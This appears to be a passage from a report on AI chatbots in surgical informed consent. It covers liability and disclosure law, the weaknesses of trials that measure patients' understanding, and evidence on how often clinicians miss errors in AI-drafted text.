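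*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for an American society of surgeons, divides the risks of surgical AI into those from the system, the clinician using it and the institution. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the surgeon the ultimate decision-maker, but they think developers may also be liable for defective design or for failing to warn about a known problem, and hospitals for introducing or supervising AI carelessly. Most of the paper concerns AI that helps with diagnosis or the operation, but the same division works for consent.

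In Robin's case, blame depends partly on why the app left out hoarseness. If the hospital gave it an old leaflet that didn't mention the breathing tube, the hospital is the obvious one to blame. If the leaflet did mention it, and the developer knew the app tended to drop minor risks to keep its answers short, Robin could have a claim against the developer. The surgeon is at fault in both cases for signing without reading, but a surgeon whose hospital allows 30 seconds per transcript has a reasonable complaint against the hospital.

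Suing a developer should become easier in the European Union. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving that the company was careless. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Robin would still have to show that the app was defective and that the defect caused the injury. An app that misses one unusual risk in one conversation might not count as defective, particularly if the developer sold it for use with a surgeon's review.

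Robin's surgeon still has a duty to make sure Robin knows the risks. The hospital and the developer can't remove that duty by contract, though they can agree who pays if the app makes a mistake.

### A label or a clinician's approval

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that US states were limiting how far AI can make clinical decisions by itself, and requiring providers to disclose AI tools or, in some cases, get patients' consent to them. But consent to the use of AI wouldn't make Robin's consent to surgery valid.

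Pennsylvania had no such disclosure rule in July 2026, according to the Lewistown Sentinel (2026). Arvind Venkat, an emergency physician and state representative, has sponsored a bill to create one, but it isn't law yet. The state House passed the bill 144 to 59 on 30 September 2026, and it went to a Senate committee two weeks later, as LegiScan's *PA HB1925* shows.

The May version of the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1925* (2026) would require healthcare facilities to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a human. A knowing violation could cost up to $10,000. The House amended the bill again in September, so the details may have changed.

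The label would be some help to Robin, who might have used the contact details to ask about singing, but it wouldn't change who has to explain the operation. The May version also exempts any message that a human healthcare provider has individually "read, reviewed and approved", and California already has a similar exemption. A live chatbot couldn't use this exemption, because the conversation would be too slow if someone had to approve each answer before the patient saw it. A hospital that sends each patient a written explanation could use it, and would have an incentive to get every text approved, since patients may trust an unlabelled message more. This could encourage clinicians to approve texts without properly checking them.

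## How studies measure patient understanding

A surgeon in the UK must take reasonable care that patients know the material risks, so a hospital that buys a consent app will want to know whether patients who use it learn those risks. Researchers often report that AI improved "understanding", but they mean different things by it. Some tested patients' knowledge, while others relied on patients' opinions of how well they understood, doctors' impressions or how calm patients felt.

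*Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review by Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues published in September 2026, found only five studies in which AI helped to obtain consent. Four were randomised trials, each with a different main measure, and only one of those measures tested what patients knew.

### Testing knowledge

A knowledge test asks factual questions and counts the right answers, so researchers first have to decide what patients ought to know. *Informed Consent Prior to Coronary Angiography in a Real World Scenario* reports on 200 patients in Cologne who were about to have an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. An advisory board listed what doctors had to tell every patient, such as how long to fast and how long to lie still afterwards, and set a minimum of ten minutes for the conversation. The researchers then assessed what patients knew. Because doctors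 had to cover everything on the list, a wrong answer was unlikely to mean that the patient had not been told.

A well-known validated test is the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, which Steven Joffe and colleagues published in 2001 for people in cancer trials. ("Validated" means that researchers have checked that a questionnaire measures what it should and gives similar results when people repeat it.) The first part consists of statements that patients mark as true or false to the best of their knowledge, by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "unsure". Two of them, paraphrased, are:

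- Researchers have already proved that the treatment in this trial is the best one for my type of cancer.
- This trial has no extra risks or discomforts compared with standard treatment.

The right answer to both statements is normally "disagree". A right answer scores 100, "unsure" scores 50 and a wrong answer scores 0, and the overall score is the average. A patient who ticks "unsure" throughout therefore scores 50, the same as one who gets half the statements right and half wrong. The second part measures perceived understanding by asking patients to rate from 1 to 5 how well they understood topics such as the risks. A hospital couldn't use the questionnaire for gallbladder surgery without rewriting most of the statements and validating it again.

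Guessing can also raise scores. If a patient knows *k* of *n* answers and guesses the others from *m* options each, the expected score is:

*k* + (*n* − *k*) / *m*

A patient who knows six out of ten answers and guesses the rest will score about 8 on a true-or-false test and about 7 if each question has four options.

Aydin and colleagues (2023) tested the knowledge of patients awaiting coronary angiography in a trial in Turkey. One group received the usual explanation from a doctor, and the other asked ChatGPT questions, when it ran on GPT-3. Dababneh and colleagues report that the ChatGPT group understood the risks significantly better (p < 0.001) and that satisfaction was similar in both groups (p = 0.58).

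This is the most relevant result of the four, but it's hard to know how much to rely on it. Neither Dababneh and colleagues nor Goldschmitt and colleagues, who also reviewed the trial, report the number of patients or the size of the difference. A very small p-value doesn't mean a large benefit, since a big enough trial could produce one from a difference of half a question. Neither group says whether a doctor spoke to the ChatGPT patients before the test, or whether the people scoring it knew who had used ChatGPT. Blind scoring matters a lot if someone has to judge whether a free answer is good enough, though it matters little for multiple-choice questions.

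AuntMinnieEurope's *ChatGPT-generated consent forms prove value* reports on a study in which 62 adults read a consent form written by ChatGPT for one of two radiology procedures and 60 read the standard form. The ChatGPT group averaged 82.9% on a comprehension test and the standard-form group 77.3%, a difference of about half a question in every ten.

The timing of a test also affects the result. Koliou and colleagues cite a review in which 21 of 30 surgical studies of conventional digital tools found better comprehension soon after patients used them, but results for later recall were less consistent. A patient who uses an app at home a week before surgery should therefore take the test again on the day of surgery, because that is when they confirm the decision.

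### Nine out of ten

Suppose Robin, the singer awaiting gallbladder surgery, takes a ten-question test after using the hospital's app. Robin knows what the surgeon will remove, why the small cuts sometimes become a large one, what a bile duct injury would involve, and what might happen without surgery. Robin also correctly answers the questions about bleeding, infection, fasting, pain relief and time off work.

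The remaining question is whether the breathing tube can affect the voice. Robin answers that it can't after the anaesthetist removes it. Robin's score of 9 out of 10 is better than the average for any of the three forms in the Emanuel trial and would comfortably pass most tests. But Robin has a season of bookings and would have postponed the operation if they had known the tube could cause hoarseness.

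Another patient gets 7 out of 10, missing the questions about fasting, pain relief and time off work. A nurse can repeat those instructions before the operation, and none of them would have changed the patient's decision. If the pass mark is 8, the hospital will call this patient back, even though they knew enough to decide, and will not call Robin back.

A hospital can partly solve this by marking some questions as essential and having a clinician follow up every wrong answer to them, whatever the total score. The research consent tool Kauro is stricter, since anyone who scores less than 10 out of 10 must talk to staff. But most hospitals wouldn't mark the voice question as essential for gallbladder surgery, and many wouldn't include it at all. Without it, Robin would score 9 out of 9. A clinician therefore has to find out what matters to each patient and add a question about it to the test.

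One false belief can matter this much in real consent too. Cardiovascular Business' *Many heart patients overestimate the benefits of PCI* reports a study in which 60% of patients who had a planned procedure to open narrowed heart arteries wrongly believed it would cure their heart disease. A patient could accurately describe the tube, the balloon and the risk of bleeding and still agree to the procedure for a benefit it can't provide.

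### Quiz questions written by an LLM

Writing a good test for every operation takes a lot of work, but an LLM can draft one in seconds. A clinician gives it the approved leaflet and asks for multiple-choice questions, the right answers, and the sentence in the leaflet that supports each answer. The LLM can also write a second version, so that patients who retake the test can't rely on remembering which options were right.

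The clinician should first list what patients need to know to make the decision, then check that the questions cover the list. Without such a list, an LLM may choose facts that are easy to turn into questions, such as times and numbers. The invented drafts below show other faults to look for.

| Draft question | Problem | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| How long can hoarseness last? (days / weeks / months) | More than one answer is right, since it usually lasts days but occasionally longer | Can the breathing tube affect your voice? (no / yes, usually for a few days / yes, always permanently) |
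| Which of these is a risk of surgery? (bleeding / better eyesight / faster hair growth) | People can answer it without reading the leaflet | Which of these might mean another operation? (a bile duct injury / a sore throat / a bruise) |
| What is the medical name for removing the gallbladder? | The answer has no bearing on the decision | What might happen if you don't have the operation? |

The clinician also has to check the answer key. If the LLM marks a wrong answer as right, the software will tell patients who understood that they are wrong, and confirm the mistake of those who didn't. Trying the questions on a few people who haven't read the leaflet is an easy way to find those that can be answered without it. If those people average 7 out of 10, a patient's score of 8 is weak evidence that the patient understood the leaflet.

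If an LLM explains the operation to Robin without mentioning hoarseness and then writes the test from that conversation, the test will leave out hoarseness too, and Robin could score 10 out of 10 without knowing about it. The questions should therefore come from the clinician's list rather than from the conversation.

In a trial, researchers need to finalize the comprehension questions before the first patient takes part and give both groups the same ones. An LLM that writes new questions for each patient might be useful in a clinic, but the patients' scores wouldn't be comparable.

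### Asking patients how well they understand

Asking patients whether they understood is much quicker than testing them. The Singapore trial of PEAR had patients rate their own understanding out of five. In Berlin, Donner and colleagues asked, "How satisfied are you with your perceived level of informedness?" This question doesn't measure knowledge directly, because patients can misjudge how informed they are and can also be satisfied with knowing very little. The Berlin patients did take a knowledge test, but only before the consultation.

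Asking patients to rate their own understanding is still worthwhile, because a patient who feels lost probably needs help, even if they guessed well on a test. In the study of heart patients, for example, nearly half admitted that they had not understood or couldn't remember most of the consent information. A high rating is less informative. Robin, for example, would have given one while being wrong about the breathing tube.

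### Eighteen men and a clinician's impression

Researchers can also ask the clinician how well the patient understood. In *Real-world utility of ChatGPT in pre-vasectomy counselling, a safe and efficient practice*, Chung, Sidhom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 18 Canadian men considering a vasectomy to two groups of nine. One group talked to ChatGPT before the standard consultation, and the other had only the consultation. Clinicians rated the men's understanding at an average of 8.8 out of 10 in the ChatGPT group and 6.7 in the other (p = 0.047). Consultations were also shorter in the ChatGPT group, at 7.7 minutes against 10.6.

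With nine men per group, a few ratings can account for most of the difference between the groups' averages. The ratings varied much more in the group without ChatGPT (a standard deviation of 2.8, compared with 1.0), so one or two very low ratings may have pulled its average down. If a clinician had rated one man in that group 8 instead of 2, its average would have risen from 6.7 to about 7.4. The reported averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 0 to 4.2 points, so the real effect could be large or almost nothing.

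Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *utility of chatgpt in pre vasectomy counselling in an office based setting*, lists a planned 40 participants and describes the study as non-randomised, whereas the published abstract describes random assignment. According to Syfrah's copy, the person assessing the outcomes was not supposed to know which group each man was in. That would be difficult for a clinician during a consultation, since a man who has just used ChatGPT may well mention it.

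Even a blinded clinician could misjudge what a patient understands. A man considering a vasectomy may sound well informed because he has picked up the right vocabulary from ChatGPT, or seem to have no questions because he asks few. Neither impression shows whether he knows that he can still cause a pregnancy for weeks after the operation and needs other contraception until a test shows no sperm, so the clinician has to ask him. In the Google trial of visit preparation, clinicians' ratings didn't correlate significantly with patients' own, so the two can't both be good measures of the same thing.

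### Teach-back as a test and as a lesson

Teach-back lets the clinician compare the patient's explanation with a list of points instead of relying on a general impression. A simple scheme scores each point 2 for a correct explanation, 1 for a partial one and 0 for one that is wrong or missing. Guessing is harder than on a multiple-choice test, and the answer may reveal a false belief that nobody thought to ask about.

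Asking patients to explain what they have been told also has weaknesses. A shy patient, or one speaking a second language, may understand more than they can explain. A patient with a good memory may repeat a sentence without knowing what it means, so the clinician should ask a follow-up question such as "What would that mean for you at work?" Clinicians may also nod or finish a patient's sentence without noticing, then credit the patient with the answer.

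Teach-back can improve patients' understanding as well as measure it. Koliou and colleagues cite a systematic review in which all three interventions that combined discussion with either teach-back or a test and feedback improved comprehension. This makes trials harder to interpret. If an AI app explains an operation and uses teach-back, while the control group gets a leaflet, better scores might come mostly from the teach-back, not the AI. Researchers who use teach-back as a measure should also score the patient's first answer, before anyone corrects it.

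### Decision quality

A patient can know every fact on a list and still choose a treatment that doesn't suit them, which measures of decision quality are meant to detect. *Protocol for systematic review*, a plan for a review of decision aids for hip and knee replacement, includes both knowledge and a choice based on the patient's values in its definition of decision quality.

Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, used a narrower measure. They randomly assigned 145 patients with severe knee arthritis in Texas and analysed 129. The control group read educational material. The other 69 patients read the same material, answered questions about their preferences and got a personal forecast of the benefits and risks of a knee replacement. A machine-learning model produced the forecast from data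 about previous patients. The model was not an LLM, and patients couldn't talk to it.

The main result was a score of 68.9 out of 100 with the decision aid and 48.8 without it, a difference of about 20 points (95% confidence interval 14.2 to 26.1). The score came from five questions about the decision process, such as whether patient and surgeon discussed the reasons for and against surgery, so it measures whether they had a good conversation rather than what the patient learned from it.

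Patients used the aid alone before the consultation, then the surgeon went through the report with them. Everyone knew who was in which group. A surgeon holding a report on benefits and risks is likely to discuss them, and they are what the questions ask about. The aid may help by prompting this discussion, but the trial can't show whether the forecast was needed. The preference questions alone, which didn't require AI, might have had the same effect.

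A larger trial of the same product had a similar result. Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025), in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, analysed 201 patients, who scored 84.4 for "decision quality" with the full aid and 71.4 with education alone. The researchers deliberately left out the questionnaire's knowledge section, partly because it focused on surgery and neglected other treatments, and partly because it would have added many more questions. These reasons are sensible, but without that section the higher score doesn't show that patients knew more.

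The aid also included questions about whether patients knew enough about the benefits and risks of surgery, knew what was most important to them, and felt able to make the right decision. A clinician could usefully ask these questions before any operation, although the answers again measure perceived understanding.

Patients in the 2025 trial also rated their knee health six to nine months later. Those who had used the full aid rated it at 69.5 out of 100, compared with 47 in the other group, although similar proportions had had surgery. A better conversation seems unlikely to have improved people's knees that much. Because the patients knew which group they were in, some may have given more favourable answers about everything, including how the decision went.

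### Calm and satisfied patients

Anxiety and satisfaction are easy to measure, and both matter to patients. They become misleading when researchers treat them as signs of understanding.

Gan and colleagues measured anxiety with the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale. Its seven anxiety questions cover feelings such as tension, worry and panic, and each is scored from 0 to 3. Both groups averaged about 13.5 out of 21 at the start. After the consent discussion, the average fell to 10.48 with ChatGPT and 12.75 without it (p = 0.04). Two other anxiety scales showed the same pattern, and the groups still differed five days after surgery.

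The trial was "single-blind" because the operating surgeon, the nurse, the therapist and the person collecting the data didn't know which group each patient was in. The patients knew, and they rated their own anxiety.

As in the Shanghai trial, patients could be less anxious yet know less, so a tool that played down the risks could do well on this measure.

Satisfaction ratings have a similar problem. At discharge, Gan and colleagues asked patients to rate their preoperative education from 1 to 5. The average was 4.22 in the ChatGPT group and 3.43 in the comparison group. The researchers intended this single question to assess comprehension and later concluded that ChatGPT had improved patients' understanding of their arthritis, but they never tested that understanding. Patients who are happy with the result of their knee surgery may also rate the education before it more highly.

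In the Turkish trial, patients who had used ChatGPT understood the risks better but were no more satisfied, so a study that measured only satisfaction would have found no benefit.

### The two reviews of 2026

Together, the four trials provide much less evidence about understanding than their headlines suggest.

| Trial | Patients analysed | Clinician's part in the AI group | Main measure | Blind assessment? |
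|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aydin and colleagues | Not given in the reviews' accounts | Not described in the reviews' accounts | Knowledge of risks | Not described in the reviews' accounts |
| Chung and colleagues | 18 | Standard consultation after ChatGPT | Clinician's rating | Planned, but hard to achieve |
| Gan and colleagues | 55 | Vetted and explained ChatGPT's answers | Patient's anxiety | No, patients rated themselves and knew their group |
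| Jayakumar and colleagues | 129 | Discussed the report with the patient | Decision process | No, patients and surgeons knew |

Dababneh and colleagues included 33 studies: 18 on AI's answers to patients' questions, ten on consent documents and five on obtaining consent (the fifth is the simulated tonsillectomy consent in Wales). The reviewers decided against a meta-analysis, which calculates an average effect across studies. Only reading grade had enough comparable figures to check how much the studies agreed, and about 98% of the variation between the five studies with those figures reflected real differences rather than chance. The studies had no shared measure of understanding to average, and a clinician's rating can't sensibly be combined with an anxiety score.

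The review also contains errors that affect its conclusions. It refers to three randomised trials, but its list of studies has four. It also reverses at least one set of scores. *Artificial Intelligence as a Consent Aid for Carpal Tunnel Release* (Brock, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's information about a hand operation with a standard leaflet. ChatGPT scored higher for quality (71 out of 80 against 62) but was much harder to read (grade 12.3 against 7.5). The review's table swaps the two sets of scores, so a reader would conclude that AI cut the reading grade by 39%, when ChatGPT's grade was 64% higher than the leaflet's.

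The scores for a study by Decker and colleagues (2023) also appear reversed. The table lists accuracy and completeness scores of 2.2 out of 3 for surgeons' consent documents and 1.6 for ChatGPT's, with no significant difference. Koliou and colleagues describe ChatGPT's versions as more complete and accurate than the surgeons' for six procedures. This reversal makes AI look worse, while the error about reading grade makes it look better, so the mistakes look careless rather than biased.

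A more serious problem is that Dababneh and colleagues cite Aydin, Chung and Jayakumar to conclude that patients who interacted with AI showed better understanding than those who had traditional consent. Only Aydin tested understanding. Chung reported what clinicians thought, and Jayakumar reported how the decision was discussed after patients used a tool that couldn't hold a conversation.

Koliou and colleagues, writing in October, are more cautious. They consider the direct evidence on LLMs in surgical consent limited to simulations and document analyses, and conclude that it doesn't support consent by AI alone. They separate LLMs from conventional decision aids and from models that predict risk, so a good result for the Texas decision aid isn't evidence for a chatbot. The evidence of improved patient understanding is much better for conventional interactive tools than for LLMs. In one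 review they cite, 11 of 13 conventional tools improved comprehension.

Their wording goes slightly too far, because Chung and Gan did study real patients awaiting procedures. The abstract's "mainly" is more accurate. But neither trial tested what patients knew, so the cautious conclusion is right about understanding. Research on AI outside consent has a similar gap. Yapıcı (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, examined 172 publications on AI in joint replacement and could confirm an observed benefit to patients or workflow in only eight.

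### Separating the AI's effect from the clinician's

In the trials by Chung, Gan and Jayakumar, patients in the AI group also talked to a clinician before the researchers measured the main outcome. A good result could therefore mean that the AI explained well, that the clinician made up for a poor explanation, or that the AI prompted a better conversation. A hospital needs to know which of these happened, because it may want to shorten the clinician's part.

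Researchers could randomly assign both how patients receive information and when they take the knowledge test. Half the patients would use the AI tool, and half would get the same approved information in a leaflet. Within each half, some would take the test before seeing the clinician and others afterwards. Every patient would still see the clinician before signing anything, so nobody would have to consent based on the AI tool alone. Each patient would take the test only once before signing, because an early test might prompt them to ask the clinician about questions they found difficult.

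The results might look like these invented averages:

| | Tested before the clinician | Tested after the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | 60% | 76% |
| AI tool | 70% | 78% |

Here the AI group scores 10 points higher than the leaflet group before seeing the clinician, but only 2 points higher afterwards. Seeing the clinician raises scores by 16 points in the leaflet group and 8 in the AI group. A trial that tested patients only at the end would find just the 2-point difference. It would find the same difference if the AI group had scored 50% before seeing the clinician and the clinician had then corrected a series of errors, although that tool would be dangerous to use with less supervision.

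The test should include essential questions, and the researchers should report how many patients missed each one as well as the average score. They could also record a teach-back from each patient at the same point and have clinicians score it without knowing which group the patient was in. The researchers would first need to remove remarks that reveal the group, such as "the chatbot told me". A second test on the day of surgery would show what patients remembered.

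In their letter about the knee replacement trial, Cai and colleagues argued that the surgeon's experience could also affect the result, so each clinician should see patients from all four groups. They also suggested a comparison group whose surgeons could use a search engine. In the new trial, a third group of patients could search the web, which would show whether an LLM offers any benefit beyond a web search. Cai and colleagues point out that patients who watch a doctor use ChatGPT may try it at home, and patients in the leaflet group might do so as well, so the researchers should ask about this. They should also time the consultations, since a tool that saves ten minutes without changing understanding may still be worth having.

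Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If patients' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, they would need about 250 patients to detect the 10-point difference before the clinician's visit. They would need nearly 800 to show that the AI's benefit shrinks from 10 points to 2 after the visit. Chung and colleagues had 18 patients, and Gan and colleagues had 55.

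## How well clinicians catch AI errors

A clinician's review of an AI consent tool protects patients only if the clinician catches the tool's mistakes. California law treats reviewed messages differently from unreviewed ones but sets no standard for the review.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. They must tell the patient that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. This notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay on screen throughout an online chat. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed it as existing law in August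 2026.

Neither duty applies if the message has been "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". The law doesn't define "read" or "reviewed", so a doctor who skims the message seems to qualify as much as one who checks every sentence against a guideline. The reviewer doesn't need to know the procedure, because a "health care provider" is anyone licensed under the part of California's code that covers the healing professions, including dentists, optometrists and vets. California's law also doesn't mention approving the message, which Pennsylvania's bill requires the reviewer to do.

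An earlier version of the bill was better on this point. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have required the notice even on messages a provider had reviewed, and the notice could have mentioned the review. Under the final law, a patient whose doctor only skimmed the message need not be told that AI wrote it.

### Four errors in eighteen messages

In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in AI drafts, in an experiment summarised in the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* They gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the errors remained.

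On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one of the 20 addressed all four. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 doctors failed to correct each error, and 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unchanged. These figures imply that several doctors edited a faulty draft but left the error in.

Nine in ten of the doctors nevertheless found the drafts trustworthy, and three-quarters considered them safe to use, so a hospital can't judge a tool's safety by asking the clinicians who use it.

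This was a small simulation in one hospital system, and all the doctors saw the same four errors. It had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, and a tired doctor writing without AI can leave things out too, so it doesn't show that AI made the replies worse. But it does show that reading a fluent draft can be a poor way to find its errors.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

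One likely reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which taught them to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

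Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose recommendations contained errors in half the cases. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because the other half of the cases had no errors, the loss on the cases with errors may have been about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the average also includes some who did not.

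Automation bias may not explain all of that gap. The comparison group had correct advice, which may have improved its performance. A third group without any AI would have shown whether the wrong advice made doctors perform worse than they would have alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors in dermatology answer each question alone first. The doctors then saw the answer from a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, with its cited sources, and could change their own. The system raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

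In 48 cases, the doctor's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where they thought at least one did. The effect of the sources may be smaller than this suggests, because the doctors judged the support themselves, and those who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it.

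Clinicians may still miss errors from consent tools that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), because a relevant-looking passage can make a wrong answer more persuasive. If an app cites the hospital's leaflet for a claim about blood thinners, the surgeon has to read the passage and check that it supports the claim.

Choosing experienced reviewers only partly protects against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

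Warnings may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 doctors who diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors without warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A hospital could have other models rate each consent answer the same way, but if all the models made the same mistake, a green light could make the surgeon less careful.

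There is also some evidence that doctors don't copy AI wholesale. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that doctors weren't adopting the chatbot's assessments directly. But they didn't plant any errors, and copying would be hard to detect when the doctor would have reached the same conclusion anyway.

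### Would surgeons do better with consent?

All these experiments concern patient messages or diagnosis. None tested whether clinicians catch errors planted in a consent form or in the transcript of a consent conversation, so the share of errors that doctors missed in Biro's study, two-thirds, is not an estimate of what they would miss in consent materials.

The closest evidence comes from a Beijing study in which specialists' fidelity scores barely reflected the LLM's hallucinations. However, the specialists were scoring whole texts, and reviewers told to look for errors might have found more.

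Surgeons might well catch more errors than the primary care doctors in Biro's study. A surgeon who removes gallbladders every week knows the operation well and would read about the same few risks each time, whereas a primary care doctor's inbox can contain almost anything. The surgeon also isn't asking the AI for help with a difficult diagnosis, so is less tempted to defer to it. But reading the same explanation over and over is dull, and omissions are still easy to miss.

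### A doctor's approval before the advice

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a restricted version of a diagnostic chatbot from Google. To try to make oversight easier, g-AMIE withholds its advice from patients until a doctor has approved it.

1. The patient describes the problem to g-AMIE by text, and it asks about symptoms and medical history. It must not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle changes for that patient. A second AI agent screens every reply for such advice and can have it rewritten up to three times.
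2. g-AMIE then writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient, with a proposed diagnosis and plan.
3. A doctor sees the full transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The doctor can edit everything except the transcript.
4. The doctor either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. Each case went to g-AMIE, to an early-career doctor, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all barred from giving advice. Twenty experienced doctors reviewed the results without knowing who or what had interviewed the patient. Other doctors then rated the overall quality of the conversation, note and decision together, and judged whether the overseeing doctor's decision was appropriate, whether the record was good enough for the patient's later care, and whether any forbidden advice had slipped through.

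The overseeing doctors sent g-AMIE's message, with or without changes, in 93.3% of cases. The independent doctors considered that decision appropriate in only half of all cases. In 43.3%, they thought the doctor had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7%, they thought there wasn't enough information to send one. The approval rate alone would therefore make the system look much more reliable than the independent doctors judged it to be.

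The overseeing doctors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13, according to the independent doctors' ratings. Few edits helped, partly because the diagnoses were already good. The two sets of doctors may also have had different ideas of what the documents were for, and the overseeing doctors had no special training in the task.

Oversight took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation, but that comparison uses timings from an earlier study. The doctors interviewed afterwards found editing mentally demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long. But they consistently caught invented details, according to Vedadi and colleagues. One note left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore listed gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A doctor with only the note would have had little chance of noticing the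 omission.

A consent tool couldn't operate under quite the same ban, because its purpose is to explain a particular patient's risks. But a hospital could use the same order of events. The app would ask Robin about work, worries and medical history, then draft an explanation for the surgeon to correct before Robin saw it. Robin would have to wait for answers, but wouldn't have to unlearn the errors the surgeon had corrected.

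### Six things to count

A hospital can measure supervision in several ways, and most of them mislead when used alone.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | The share of known errors that the reviewer caught | A wrong parking charge counts as much as a wrong instruction about blood thinners |
| Harmful errors missed | Missed errors that could injure a patient or change the decision | These are rare, so a small test may include only one or two |
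| False alarms | Correct statements that the reviewer marked as wrong | A reviewer who approves everything has none |
| Edits | Changes to the text | The reviewer may polish the wording and leave the error in |
| Review time | Minutes spent on each text | An open window doesn't mean that anyone is reading |
| Referrals | Cases passed to a more senior or specialised clinician | A low number may mean few problems or few that anyone noticed |

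Detection rates should be considered alongside false alarm rates, because a surgeon who marked every statement as wrong would catch every error without separating errors from correct statements. Suppose a surgeon reads 100 statements, ten of them wrong, and marks 14 as errors. If eight of those 14 are wrong, the detection rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 6 out of 90, or about 7%.

Calculating a detection rate also requires knowing how many errors there were. The error count from the PEAR trial, for instance, doesn't show how many inaccuracies the clinicians missed. This is the main reason researchers plant errors, since they then know exactly where the errors are.

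Careful checking can use up the time that AI saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors at a rural health system. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would writing the replies themselves. Unwanted drafts are also a burden. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of their AI drafts, and that the AI wrote drafts even for the 80% of messages that got no reply. Surgeons would probably learn to ignore a consent tool's reports if it sent one after every stray question.

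### How many errors reach the patient

The number of wrong answers a patient is left with depends on the tool and the reviewer together:

errors reaching a patient = answers × error rate × share missed

In Berlin, the 12 patients with plain ChatGPT got 39 answers (3.25 each), and 38% of them contained an error, which is 1.25 errors per patient before any correction. The 12 patients in the RAG group got 4.33 answers each, and 10% contained an error, or 0.42 errors per patient. RAG cut the error rate to a quarter but errors per patient only to a third, because the RAG patients asked more questions.

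The table starts with those figures and then applies assumed detection rates. The last column borrows the rate from Biro's experiment.

| | No review | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ChatGPT | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT with RAG | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

If a reviewer catches 60% of errors, a hospital that treats 1,000 patients would leave about 500 errors uncorrected with plain ChatGPT and about 170 with RAG. The reviewer would have to catch 87% of plain ChatGPT's errors to leave only 170. Improving the tool may therefore be easier than finding a reviewer who catches that many.

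The calculation assumes that reviewers miss the same share of errors with every tool. But they may pay less attention to a tool that is nearly always right, and the errors a better tool still makes may be harder to spot. For example, a false claim is harder to spot when it appears next to a genuine source.

It also counts all errors equally. Plain ChatGPT produced 0.08 errors per patient that Donner and colleagues rated alarming, and the RAG version produced 0.17, which reverses the order. That reversal is based on only three errors, but a hospital should still do the calculation separately for harmful errors.

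### Eighteen out of twenty

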